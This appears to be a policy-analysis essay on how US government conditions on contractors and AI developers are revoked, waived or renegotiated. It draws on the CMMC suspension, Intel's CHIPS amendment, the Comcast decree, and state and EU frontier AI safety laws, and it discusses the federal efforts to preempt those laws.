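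A company's own assessment can be far from accurate, as MORSECORP's was. In 2021 it reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110. The next year a consultant told the company that its real score was minus 142, but it did not correct the figure until after it received a government subpoena. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company's invoices were false because it knew it had not met the terms.

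The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would require many contractors to pass an outside assessment before winning work. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) reports that the programme was introduced in 2020 and that a 2021 revision allowed more self-assessment and delayed the start. The first phase, based on self-assessment, did not begin until November 2025, and outside assessments were to follow on 10 November 2026.

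On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its CMMC cybersecurity requirements. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the phase would drive many companies out of defence work. Officials had decided that threatening to exclude suppliers they needed would do too much harm. They also told contracting staff to remove the outside assessments from existing contracts, according to the National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). On 3 September a class deviation made the suspension binding.

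Cost was the main objection. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* cites a Small Business Administration estimate that each outside certification of a small company costs $593,800. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also questioned the value of certification, arguing that "compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment covers only one moment. That would be an even bigger problem for AI models, which developers update often.

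Contractors still have to protect sensitive information and assess themselves, and Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) warns that false statements can still lead to suits under the False Claims Act. The system therefore again relies mainly on contractors' own statements, some government checks and the chance that an employee will report a false one.

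A frontier developer could easily afford a certification at this price, which is about 0.4% of the $150 million annual profit in the earlier example. But the Pentagon would have more trouble replacing one of the few companies that make frontier models than one small machine shop, so a required outside assessment of AI security would be more credible if it applied before the agency came to rely on the model.

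By late November 2026 the Pentagon had not restored the outside assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in October that the review's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. At a congressional hearing on 18 November, the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass an assessment. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that he wanted clearer marking of the information companies had to protect, not a lower standard.

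Some companies have kept working towards certification without the requirement. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a company that assesses contractors under the programme, 78.2% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that only 23.3% of main contractors were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. Redspin benefits from demand for certification, and the survey measured effort, not security. Still, a large customer can keep demanding a safeguard from its suppliers after the government has stopped. An integrator that sells AI to agencies could do the same with a model's developer if it had enough bargaining power.

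## How conditions are revoked, waived or rewritten

The Pentagon suspended its outside security assessments four months before they were due to begin, so most contractors never had to pass one. A president can end a condition already in force by revoking the order behind it, and an agency can do so by replacing the standard clause that puts it into contracts. Officials can also waive the condition for one recipient, stop enforcing it, or rewrite the agreement with the company.

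### Who decides, and who can object

| How the condition ends | Who decides | Speed | Notice owed | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking the order | The president | A day | None | Almost nobody |
| Replacing the standard clause | The agency, or the council that writes federal procurement rules | Days by class deviation, often a year or more by rulemaking | Public comment on significant changes, with exceptions | Bidders, mainly against new duties |
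| Waiving it for one recipient | An agency official | Days to months | Only what a statute or contract requires | Perhaps a competitor that can show unlawful harm |
| Stopping enforcement | The agency | Immediately | None | Almost nobody |
| Renegotiating | The agency and the recipient | Days to months | Usually none, though listed companies must tell investors about major deals | Losing bidders or shareholders, in some cases |

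A president can revoke an executive order just by signing another. Most orders, including Order 14409, contain a sentence denying anyone a right to sue under them, so a person who wanted a testing duty to continue would have no claim when it ended.

A class deviation can remove a safety term as quickly as it can add one, though replacing a clause by rulemaking is slower. Few bidders would protest the removal of a duty, because it cuts their costs. A company that had already paid for compliance might protest to make its rivals pay too, but it would probably lose. The Government Accountability Office, which hears many bid protests, generally refuses to consider demands for stricter specifications.

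When an agency stops enforcing a condition, courts rarely intervene. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of unapproved drugs for lethal injections. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review a decision not to enforce unless Congress has limited the agency's discretion. A statute that orders an agency to recover money is therefore harder for the agency to ignore than one that merely allows recovery.

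An agency that stops enforcing a duty leaves it in place, as BIS did with the AI Diffusion rule for about 18 months before rescinding it. A developer that ignores an unenforced term risks enforcement by a later administration or a whistleblower suit over a false certification. A waiver or a signed amendment gives the developer better protection.

### Adding a duty is harder than dropping one

Suppose a 50-year federal lease requires the tenant to let CAISI test its models. If a new secretary wants the tenant to report incidents as well, the tenant can refuse or ask for something in return, unless the lease reserves a power to add duties. If the next secretary wants to drop the testing term, the tenant will readily agree. Federal officials generally may not give away a valuable contract right for nothing, but a modest concession from the tenant, such as slightly higher rent, will often be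 enough.

The people the tests protect have no part in either negotiation. They did not sign the lease, and under *Astra* they usually cannot sue to enforce it. A losing bidder might argue that the agency should have reopened the bidding because the relaxed lease differs so much from the one it competed for, but it would be trying to win the site rather than restore the tests.

Congress can still impose new duties on the tenant by statute. Whether the government then owes the tenant money depends on the contract. The leading precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), which arose from the collapse of hundreds of savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in the 1980s. The federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to close them all, so regulators encouraged investors to take over failing thrifts. In return, regulators let the investors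 count "supervisory goodwill", the amount by which a thrift's purchase price exceeded the fair value of its identifiable assets, towards required capital reserves.

In 1989 Congress barred thrifts from counting this goodwill. Regulators seized two of the three thrifts in the case, and the third avoided seizure by raising private capital. The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Congress could change the banking rules and apply them to the thrifts, but the government had promised to bear the cost of such a change.

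The seven justices disagreed about how clear that promise had to be. Under the unmistakability doctrine, courts read a contract as giving up a sovereign power only if it does so in unmistakable terms. Justice Souter, writing for four justices, thought the doctrine did not apply because the contracts only decided who would bear the risk of a new law. Justice Scalia and two others applied the doctrine but found the promise clear enough. A developer that wants this protection would therefore be wise to get the promise written out in full.

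A company gets little protection from a contract that does not mention future regulation. In *Merrion v. Jicarilla Apache Tribe* (1982), a tribe had leased land to oil and gas companies in exchange for royalties and later taxed their production. The Supreme Court held that the tribe kept its power to tax even though the leases did not mention it. By the same reasoning, a data-centre tenant whose lease did not mention future AI laws would have to obey the Senate testing bill, at its own expense, if Congress passed it.

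Suppose the new tests cost Developer A $100 million, as in the earlier example. If the Army had promised to cover the cost of new testing laws, A would still have to run the tests but could claim the $100 million. If the Army had made the same promise to ten tenants with similar costs, a testing law could cost the government $1 billion. Souter acknowledged that such promises can discourage needed regulation by making it more expensive. A term that attracts developers to federal land could therefore make a later safety statute harder to pass.

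### Executive Order 11246, 1965 to 2025

Executive Order 11246, the 1965 affirmative-action order whose effects on employers Miller studied, also barred federal contractors from discriminating. It stayed in force through eight changes of party in the White House. President Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14173 on 21 January 2025, the day after his second inauguration.

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, the Labor Department office that enforced it had to stop immediately, but contractors could keep complying with the old rules for 90 days, according to Faegre Drinker's *President Trump Revokes Executive Order 11246* (2025). The office closed its open audits within ten days, according to Frantz Ward's *President Trump's Executive Order Rescinding Executive Order 11246*. The 90 days ended on 21 April (Inside Government Contracts, *The Executive Order 11246 Grace Period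 Ends Today, April 21*, 2025).

Existing contracts still contained the old duties. Littler's *President Trump Revokes 60-Year-Old Executive Order Requiring Equal Employment Opportunity* noted that contractors' obligations were contractual, so it was unclear how the revocation would work. A contractor that stopped complying before anyone amended its contract may have been in breach. However, only the government could have enforced the clause, and the president had just told the government not to enforce it.

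Duties that Congress had written into law survived the revocation. According to DCI Consulting's *Impact of EO 11246 Revocation Checklist*, contractors still had to follow Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act, which covers workers with disabilities, and VEVRAA, a statute that covers veterans. The same Labor Department office had enforced these duties and those under the revoked order, often against the same companies. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Ends Federal Contractor Affirmative Action* (2025) therefore advised contractors to work out which parts of their compliance programmes came from the order and which had another legal basis.

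The new order also imposed a condition in the opposite direction, requiring agencies to make contractors and grant recipients certify that they do not run diversity programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. A company may keep the better recruitment methods that Miller thought explained the old order's lasting effect, but a hiring target it once adopted to satisfy the government could now expose it to a fraud suit. Companies could also be penalised for AI guardrails they adopted to satisfy the government, since the Pentagon has already treated a developer's restrictions as a supply chain risk.

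### The terms Intel kept and shed

The CHIPS Act pays companies to build and modernise semiconductor factories in the United States. Some conditions are in the statute, and the Commerce Department wrote others into its agreement with each company. Intel's agreement, signed in November 2024, was worth up to $7.865 billion. By August 2025 the department had paid about $2.2 billion of that, and Trump administration officials wanted Intel shares in exchange for the rest.

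Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for 22 August, the government would pay the remaining $5.695 billion early, plus up to $3.175 billion under Secure Enclave, a separate programme to make chips for national security. In return, Intel would issue up to 433 million shares, which The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026) puts at about 9.9% of the company. The department also agreed to treat Intel's old obligations as discharged as far as the law allowed, except those tied to Secure Enclave.

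Five days later the two sides signed an amendment. The table follows Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for 27 August, which includes the full text.

| Term | Main basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on expanding chip production in countries such as China | Statute | Kept |
| Limits on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Statute | Kept |
| Spending the award only on eligible uses | Statute | Kept |
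| Commitments to workers and communities | Statute | Kept until project "completion" |
| Repayment if projects finish late | Statute | Kept, with "completion" redefined |
| Milestones before each payment | Contract | Deleted |
| Government share of cash flow above set thresholds | Contract | Deleted |
| Detailed reporting and workforce terms | Contract | Mostly deleted |

The statutory terms stayed in force because Commerce could not release Intel from an Act of Congress. The amendment let Intel move money between its projects, but no project could receive more than $3 billion. The U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* sets that ceiling, and only a presidential certification can lift it. Deleting the annex on construction wages also could not repeal any wage duty that Congress had imposed, and Intel promised to follow all applicable law.

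The August amendment kept the repayment term but left it with little effect. Under the version of the Act in the U.S. Code (2021), the Secretary of Commerce must progressively recover an award, up to the full amount, if a project misses its target dates. The Secretary can waive recovery only after formally finding that the company could not have foreseen or controlled the causes of the delay, and after notifying Congress. The amendment counted a project as complete once Intel had spent, across all its projects together, at least the total value of the award.

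Intel certified that it had already spent that much. Under the new definition, every project appears to have been complete when the deal closed, including one in Ohio where Intel had said the first factory would not be finished until 2030 or later. The change also affected the worker commitments, since breaking them counted as a default only before a project was complete. The two sides could achieve much of what a waiver does without the formal finding it requires.

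A critic could argue that Congress wanted finished factories and that Commerce could not avoid the waiver rules by redefining the word. The department could answer that the Act leaves target dates to the Secretary and that Intel had spent far more than the government had paid. It is hard to identify anyone who could bring the argument to court, since the workers who lost the detailed terms did not sign the agreement. Congress told the Commerce Department's inspector general to audit whether recipients keep their worker commitments, but an audit would not restore the deleted terms.

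Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued in Delaware in March 2026, calling the share deal illegal and "extortionary", and the Commerce Department moved the case to federal court on 10 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). If a judge voided the deal, the status of the old terms would become uncertain. But Paisner sued on behalf of Intel, which has no interest in stricter duties to the government.

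Under the new deal, if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%, the government can instead buy up to 240 million more Intel shares at $20 each during the first five years. This condition discourages Intel from selling the foundry but creates no duty to workers. The Commerce Department must also vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, with some exceptions, so it could not easily use them to restore the terms it dropped. Intel warned investors that the department could amend the agreement on its own to comply with future changes in federal law.

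A safety obligation could be weakened in the same way if Congress wrote it loosely. Suppose a statute required every subsidised developer to "complete an evaluation" of each model. The original contract might define an evaluation as 30 days of government testing, and a later amendment might redefine it as a report by the developer. The developer would still be complying with the statute, which would not have changed.

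### Comcast after the court ruling

In January 2011 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Justice Department allowed the cable company Comcast to take control of the broadcaster NBCUniversal, but both barred Comcast from discriminating against internet video on its network. This condition was a form of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The FCC had adopted similar rules for the whole industry a few weeks earlier, but eCampus News (2011) explained that those rules would probably face a court challenge and that the condition would hold Comcast to them anyway.

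Comcast's consent also helped the FCC adopt the condition. The Republican commissioners opposed the general rules and did not want to vote for them in another form. According to Next TV's *What Next?*, Comcast and the FCC's chairman, Julius Genachowski, solved this by removing the provision from the text before the vote. Comcast then filed a letter agreeing to the provision, which made it an enforceable part of the order. Robert McDowell, the senior Republican, could then vote for the merger without voting for net neutrality. Comcast gave up little by making the promise, since it had already accepted the FCC's compromise rules, as Next TV's *Comcast/NBCU Down With D.C. Deals* notes.

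In January 2014 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's general net neutrality rules. Comcast still had to follow them until January 2018, according to Fortune's *Comcast-TWC merger might help the cause of net neutrality* (2014). When it tried to buy Time Warner Cable, Comcast described itself as "the only ISP in the country" still legally bound by the old rules and argued that the purchase would extend those protections to millions more people, according to International Business Times' *FCC Net Neutrality Rules*.

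The condition still protected Comcast's customers after the court ruled, but other internet providers were free of the old rules from that day. Comcast dropped the purchase in 2015, the year the FCC adopted new general rules. The FCC voted to repeal those rules in December 2017, and Comcast's seven-year term ended the next month, when its customers were about to lose the general protection too.

Ending the condition early would have been difficult. The FCC could have changed its own order, but the Justice Department's terms were in a court judgment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *[Proposed] Final Judgment* lists California, Florida, Missouri, Texas and Washington as plaintiffs alongside the federal government. A later administration that wanted to release Comcast from those terms would have had to persuade a judge, and the five states could have objected.

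An AI contract could copy this design by listing the duties in a state or federal AI law that might not survive in court. A promise to "comply with applicable AI law" would no longer impose those duties if a court struck the law down, but a promise to carry out the listed tests for seven years would still apply.

### How long orders and statutes last

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, studied how long executive orders last by examining all those revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, a method from medical research that estimates how various factors change the chance that something will end at a given time. She theorized that an order's lifespan depends partly on fixed features of the order and partly on the changing political climate. For example, she expected orders signed under divided government to last longer, because a president facing a hostile Congress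 tends to write more moderate ones. Her results supported the theory.

In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 old orders with a single order, accounting for about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. His White House called them obsolete or inactive, so their revocation is weak evidence about political conflict. When Thrower left out Reagan's order, her main effects became weaker.

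Presidents have formally revoked about a quarter of executive orders. That low share makes orders look more durable than they are, since many of the rest had served their purpose and others stopped being enforced without being repealed. New presidents tend to target the orders they care about. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama nine of Bush's and Trump 11 of Obama's.

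An order's content also affects whether it is revoked. In data extended to 2021, orders that directly moved, released or set aside government property or staff were about 9 percentage points less likely to be revoked. A president cannot easily recover land that a predecessor has sold, but can end a continuing duty at once. Changes of party in the White House led to revocation mainly for orders with continuing effects. Biden's lease order fits this pattern only loosely, because Trump revoked it before Biden had leased any land. However, Trump kept the plan to offer federal sites but dropped the testing duty, which is consistent with the pattern.

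Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan (2008) studied when Congress changes major laws. They argued that complex laws are more likely to change because their effects are uncertain at first, and that divisive laws give later majorities more opportunity to reopen them. A statute on frontier AI could easily be both complex and divisive. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) followed federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003, and found that a programme's survival depended strongly on the party make-up of later Congresses.

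None of these studies directly compares orders with statutes. Revoking an order, amending a law and closing a programme are different outcomes, and an amendment can strengthen a law. The studies do show that statutes are not permanent and that politics affects how long they last.

The effect of even small differences in the yearly chance of repeal can be large. If that chance stays the same,

average life in years = 1 ÷ yearly chance of repeal

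The rates in this table are invented.

| Yearly chance of repeal | Average life | Chance of lasting 4 years | Chance of lasting 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 92% | 82% |
| 5% | 20 years | 81% | 60% |
| 10% | 10 years | 66% | 35% |
| 25% | 4 years | 32% | 6% |

In reality the chance of repeal jumps when the presidency changes party. If an order faces a 2% chance in most years but a 50% chance every eighth year, when the other party takes over, it lasts about 13 years on average, compared with 50 if the chance were always 2%. An order signed just before such a change, as Biden's lease order was, faces the 50% chance almost immediately.

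The odds of repeal also vary widely between orders. Order 11246 survived eight changes of party. If it had faced a 50% chance of repeal at each one, its chance of surviving all eight would have been less than 1%. Presidents who disliked the order must have thought that revoking it would hurt them more than leaving it alone.

### What makes a condition last

Precise statutory text protects a condition best. Intel's foreign restrictions survived the renegotiation. Its statutory repayment duty nominally survived too, but the contract determined what "completion" meant. Congress could avoid this problem for AI by defining a test in the statute and requiring an agency to explain publicly why it is waiving the test before it does so.

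A long fixed term helps keep conditions in place if Congress sets it. Under eCFR's *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions*, the limits on foreign chip factories last ten years from the date of the award, regardless of what the company and the department prefer. A term set only by contract keeps either side from leaving early on its own, but the two can agree to change it. Intel and the department rewrote their original agreement after nine months.

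Requiring several bodies to agree can also make repeal much less likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of two agencies has a 25% chance of wanting to end a condition in any year. If either can end it alone, the condition lasts 2.3 years on average. If both must agree and they decide independently, it lasts 16 years on average. Two departments under the same president are unlikely to be that independent. The CHIPS Act makes the Commerce Secretary consult the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence on some waivers, but the president chooses all three, and neither of the officials consulted has a veto. The five states in the Comcast case were more independent of one another because they answered to their own voters.

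Companies have less reason to seek repeal once they have paid for compliance. Suppose a developer must keep model weights in a secure facility that costs $80 million to build and $5 million a year to run. Repealing the duty before construction saves the developer both costs, while repealing it afterwards saves at most $5 million a year.

A condition can also create its own supporters. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, which models the politics mathematically, argues that unilateral action, often assumed to be easy to reverse, can last if it strengthens the interest groups that favour it. A sympathetic president's order may help a group that is too weak to get a law through Congress, and the group, once stronger, can soften opposition to the policy. A testing condition might strengthen independent AI evaluators in this way, bringing them customers and experienced staff and giving them a reason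 to defend the rule. Such support takes time to build, and Biden's lease order did not last long enough.

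## Imposing the same obligations by statute or rule

By December 2026, three American states and the European Union had laws that imposed safety obligations on frontier developers, whether or not they wanted land, chips or contracts from the government. These laws are harder to undo than executive orders or agency agreements, but legislators weakened or delayed several AI laws before they took effect.

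### Three states, one template

*California SB 53* (2025) came first. It was enacted on 29 September 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Senate testing bill. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

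A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it finds and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. When the developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

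The developer decides what its framework promises, but the state can fine it for breaking those promises. The fines make a voluntary policy enforceable, but they also give the developer a reason to promise less. A developer can weaken its framework without anyone's permission if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, whereas Intel needed the Commerce Department's signature to loosen its subsidy terms.

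Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so if a foreign spy agency stole a developer's weights, the developer might not have to report the theft until someone was hurt.

California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The fines apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act does not fine them if they fail to. The act bars retaliation against employees who report dangers but, unlike the False Claims Act, does not give them a share of any fine.

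SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A secrecy term in a defence contract could therefore override a reporting duty that the state imposes on all covered developers.

New York's version has stricter deadlines. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office before developing or running a frontier model in New York. The statement mainly covers ownership and contact details, and the act sets no safety test for accepting it, so the requirement resembles a licence only in that developers must file before they operate.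 A developer that doesn't file owes $1,000 a day, one thousandth of the Senate bill's minimum fine for skipping tests. The office can add reporting duties by regulation, so New York can respond to some new risks without passing another statute.

Illinois added a requirement for outside audits in a law that the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. An earlier version of the law, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the developer from tying the auditor's fee to the result and gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

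The audit covers compliance with the act, not whether a model is safe, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year. Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI researchers may lack experience with formal audits.

A bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in May would address weak frameworks directly by having the new office adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028.

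States can also use statutes to offer developers benefits in exchange for safety measures. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. No private party can offer this protection from lawsuits, which would be worth most to developers that fear the largest claims.

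Lawmakers estimated that the three states together account for roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Developer B could avoid a federal lease by training on private land, but to avoid these laws it would have to give up that market and move its work elsewhere.

### The EU's wider duties and larger fines

The EU AI Act covers more developers than the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. The developer must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply to American companies that offer their models in the EU.

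The EU AI Act's obligations for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and a far smaller share for the biggest companies.

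The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, if the developer's documents are insufficient or a systemic risk needs investigating. It can then require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
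| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual compliance audit | Commission may evaluate the model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher |

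### A command under an old statute

A president can sometimes impose a duty on every developer without a new law. President Biden tried this in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Congress passed the act during the Korean War to let the government direct industry towards military needs. The act also lets the government demand information from companies, and wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

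Biden told the Commerce Department to use this power to make companies training "dual-use foundation models" report their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) defined these as large general models that perform well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that people could easily modify to do so. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

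The order did not require companies to run new tests, but it applied without their consent. It was direct regulation, which the president imposed using power delegated by Congress. Critics argued that a law about defence production could not authorise general oversight of commercial software. The government answered that it needed to know what the industry could build for defence and how well companies protected what they built. No court settled whether the law authorised the order.

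In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A finished rule would have stayed in force until the department formally withdrew it. The reporting duty bound every developer above the threshold, as a statute would, but it was as easy to cancel as Biden's lease terms because it depended on an executive order.

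### Challenges to compelled disclosure

A statute that binds everyone can still be struck down. The state laws depend on making developers publish information, so a developer could challenge them under the First Amendment. Requirements to disclose purely factual information are the easiest to defend against such a challenge.

The most difficult precedent for California is *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024). A state law required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce that risk. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California, upheld an order blocking the requirement because it made companies give opinions on a controversial subject and pushed them to censor content. A developer could argue that a frontier AI framework also forces it to state opinions, because it must decide which risks are serious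 enough to act on.

California could answer that SB 53 concerns mass casualties and large-scale damage rather than offensive material, and that each company sets its own risk thresholds. The act also lets developers redact trade secrets, which makes it harder for them to claim that the state has taken their property. These redactions leave the public with less information.

A successful challenge would probably not invalidate the whole law. SB 53 has a severability clause, which keeps the remaining provisions in force if a court strikes one down. A court could find the duty to publish a framework unconstitutional and leave the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers intact. New York's act has a similar clause.

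### Federal attempts to displace state law

Congress can also preempt state statutes. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

President Trump then acted alone by issuing Executive Order 14365. It created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also contained the restriction on BEAD grants, which applies to the money a state has left after paying for its broadband networks.

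Neither measure repeals a state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush did not bind state courts because neither Congress nor a treaty had given him that authority. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center made the same point about AI in December 2025, writing that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

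The broadband threat is a conditional benefit, with states as the recipients. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of some highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, because the condition was clear and related to road safety. The link between fast internet and AI safety laws is much weaker. Congress also created BEAD in 2021 without that condition, and in 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that a president could not withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities without authority from Congress. A state that lost its funds would have good arguments on both points.

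New York passed its RAISE Act despite the threat, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* described it as the first major state AI bill to pass after the order. Political pressure seems to have worked better in Utah, which the president's party governs. A bill from Republican state representative Doug Fiefia would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told the state Senate's majority leader on 12 February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Keith reported in December that Fiefia plans to bring it back.

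Litigation has been slower. The order told the task force to argue, among other things, that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is an obstacle to that argument. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold in the state came from elsewhere. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how companies behave in other states.

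The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced it before any court ruled. In August 2026 the department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudify" AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In October the attorney general merged the task force into a new one with much wider duties, including crime and national security. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the new task force inherited the old one's open cases and staff, so the campaign could continue, though it now competes with other work.

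On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement is an agency's opinion and does not bind courts, but it could discourage a cautious legislature from passing a similar law.

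Only Congress can displace these laws with much certainty. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed preempting state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). That month 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

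Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September to require safety testing and leave state laws in place, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan published an outline that would turn the preemption clause into a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

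If the federal act required incident reports within seven days, New York's 72-hour deadline would remain in force, but California's 15-day deadline would be preempted. Other requirements would be harder to compare. A court might have to decide whether an annual compliance audit protects people better than a federal test of each model, and developers would have a reason to sue over that question.

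The state laws already allow for some federal rules. California can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal law, rule or guidance document. A developer that chooses this option and then doesn't follow the federal standard breaks California law. Companies that opted in could therefore face a state penalty for not following federal guidance that has no penalty of its own.

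If Congress preempted the frontier laws altogether, the market participant doctrine would still let states set terms for the AI they buy. States could also sue under general laws, which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it knowingly released an unsafe product. In September the state asked for an order barring the company from developing new models without safety guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. Such an order would impose a safety obligation on one company without a new AI statute.

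### Changes before the start date

So far, legislators have done more than federal officials to weaken these laws, mostly after passing them but before they took effect.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions about people, such as hiring. Legislators postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026, then replaced it on 14 May, before it took effect, with a law based mainly on notices to the public. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted in July that the FTC's proposal singled out the Colorado law even though the state had already repealed it.

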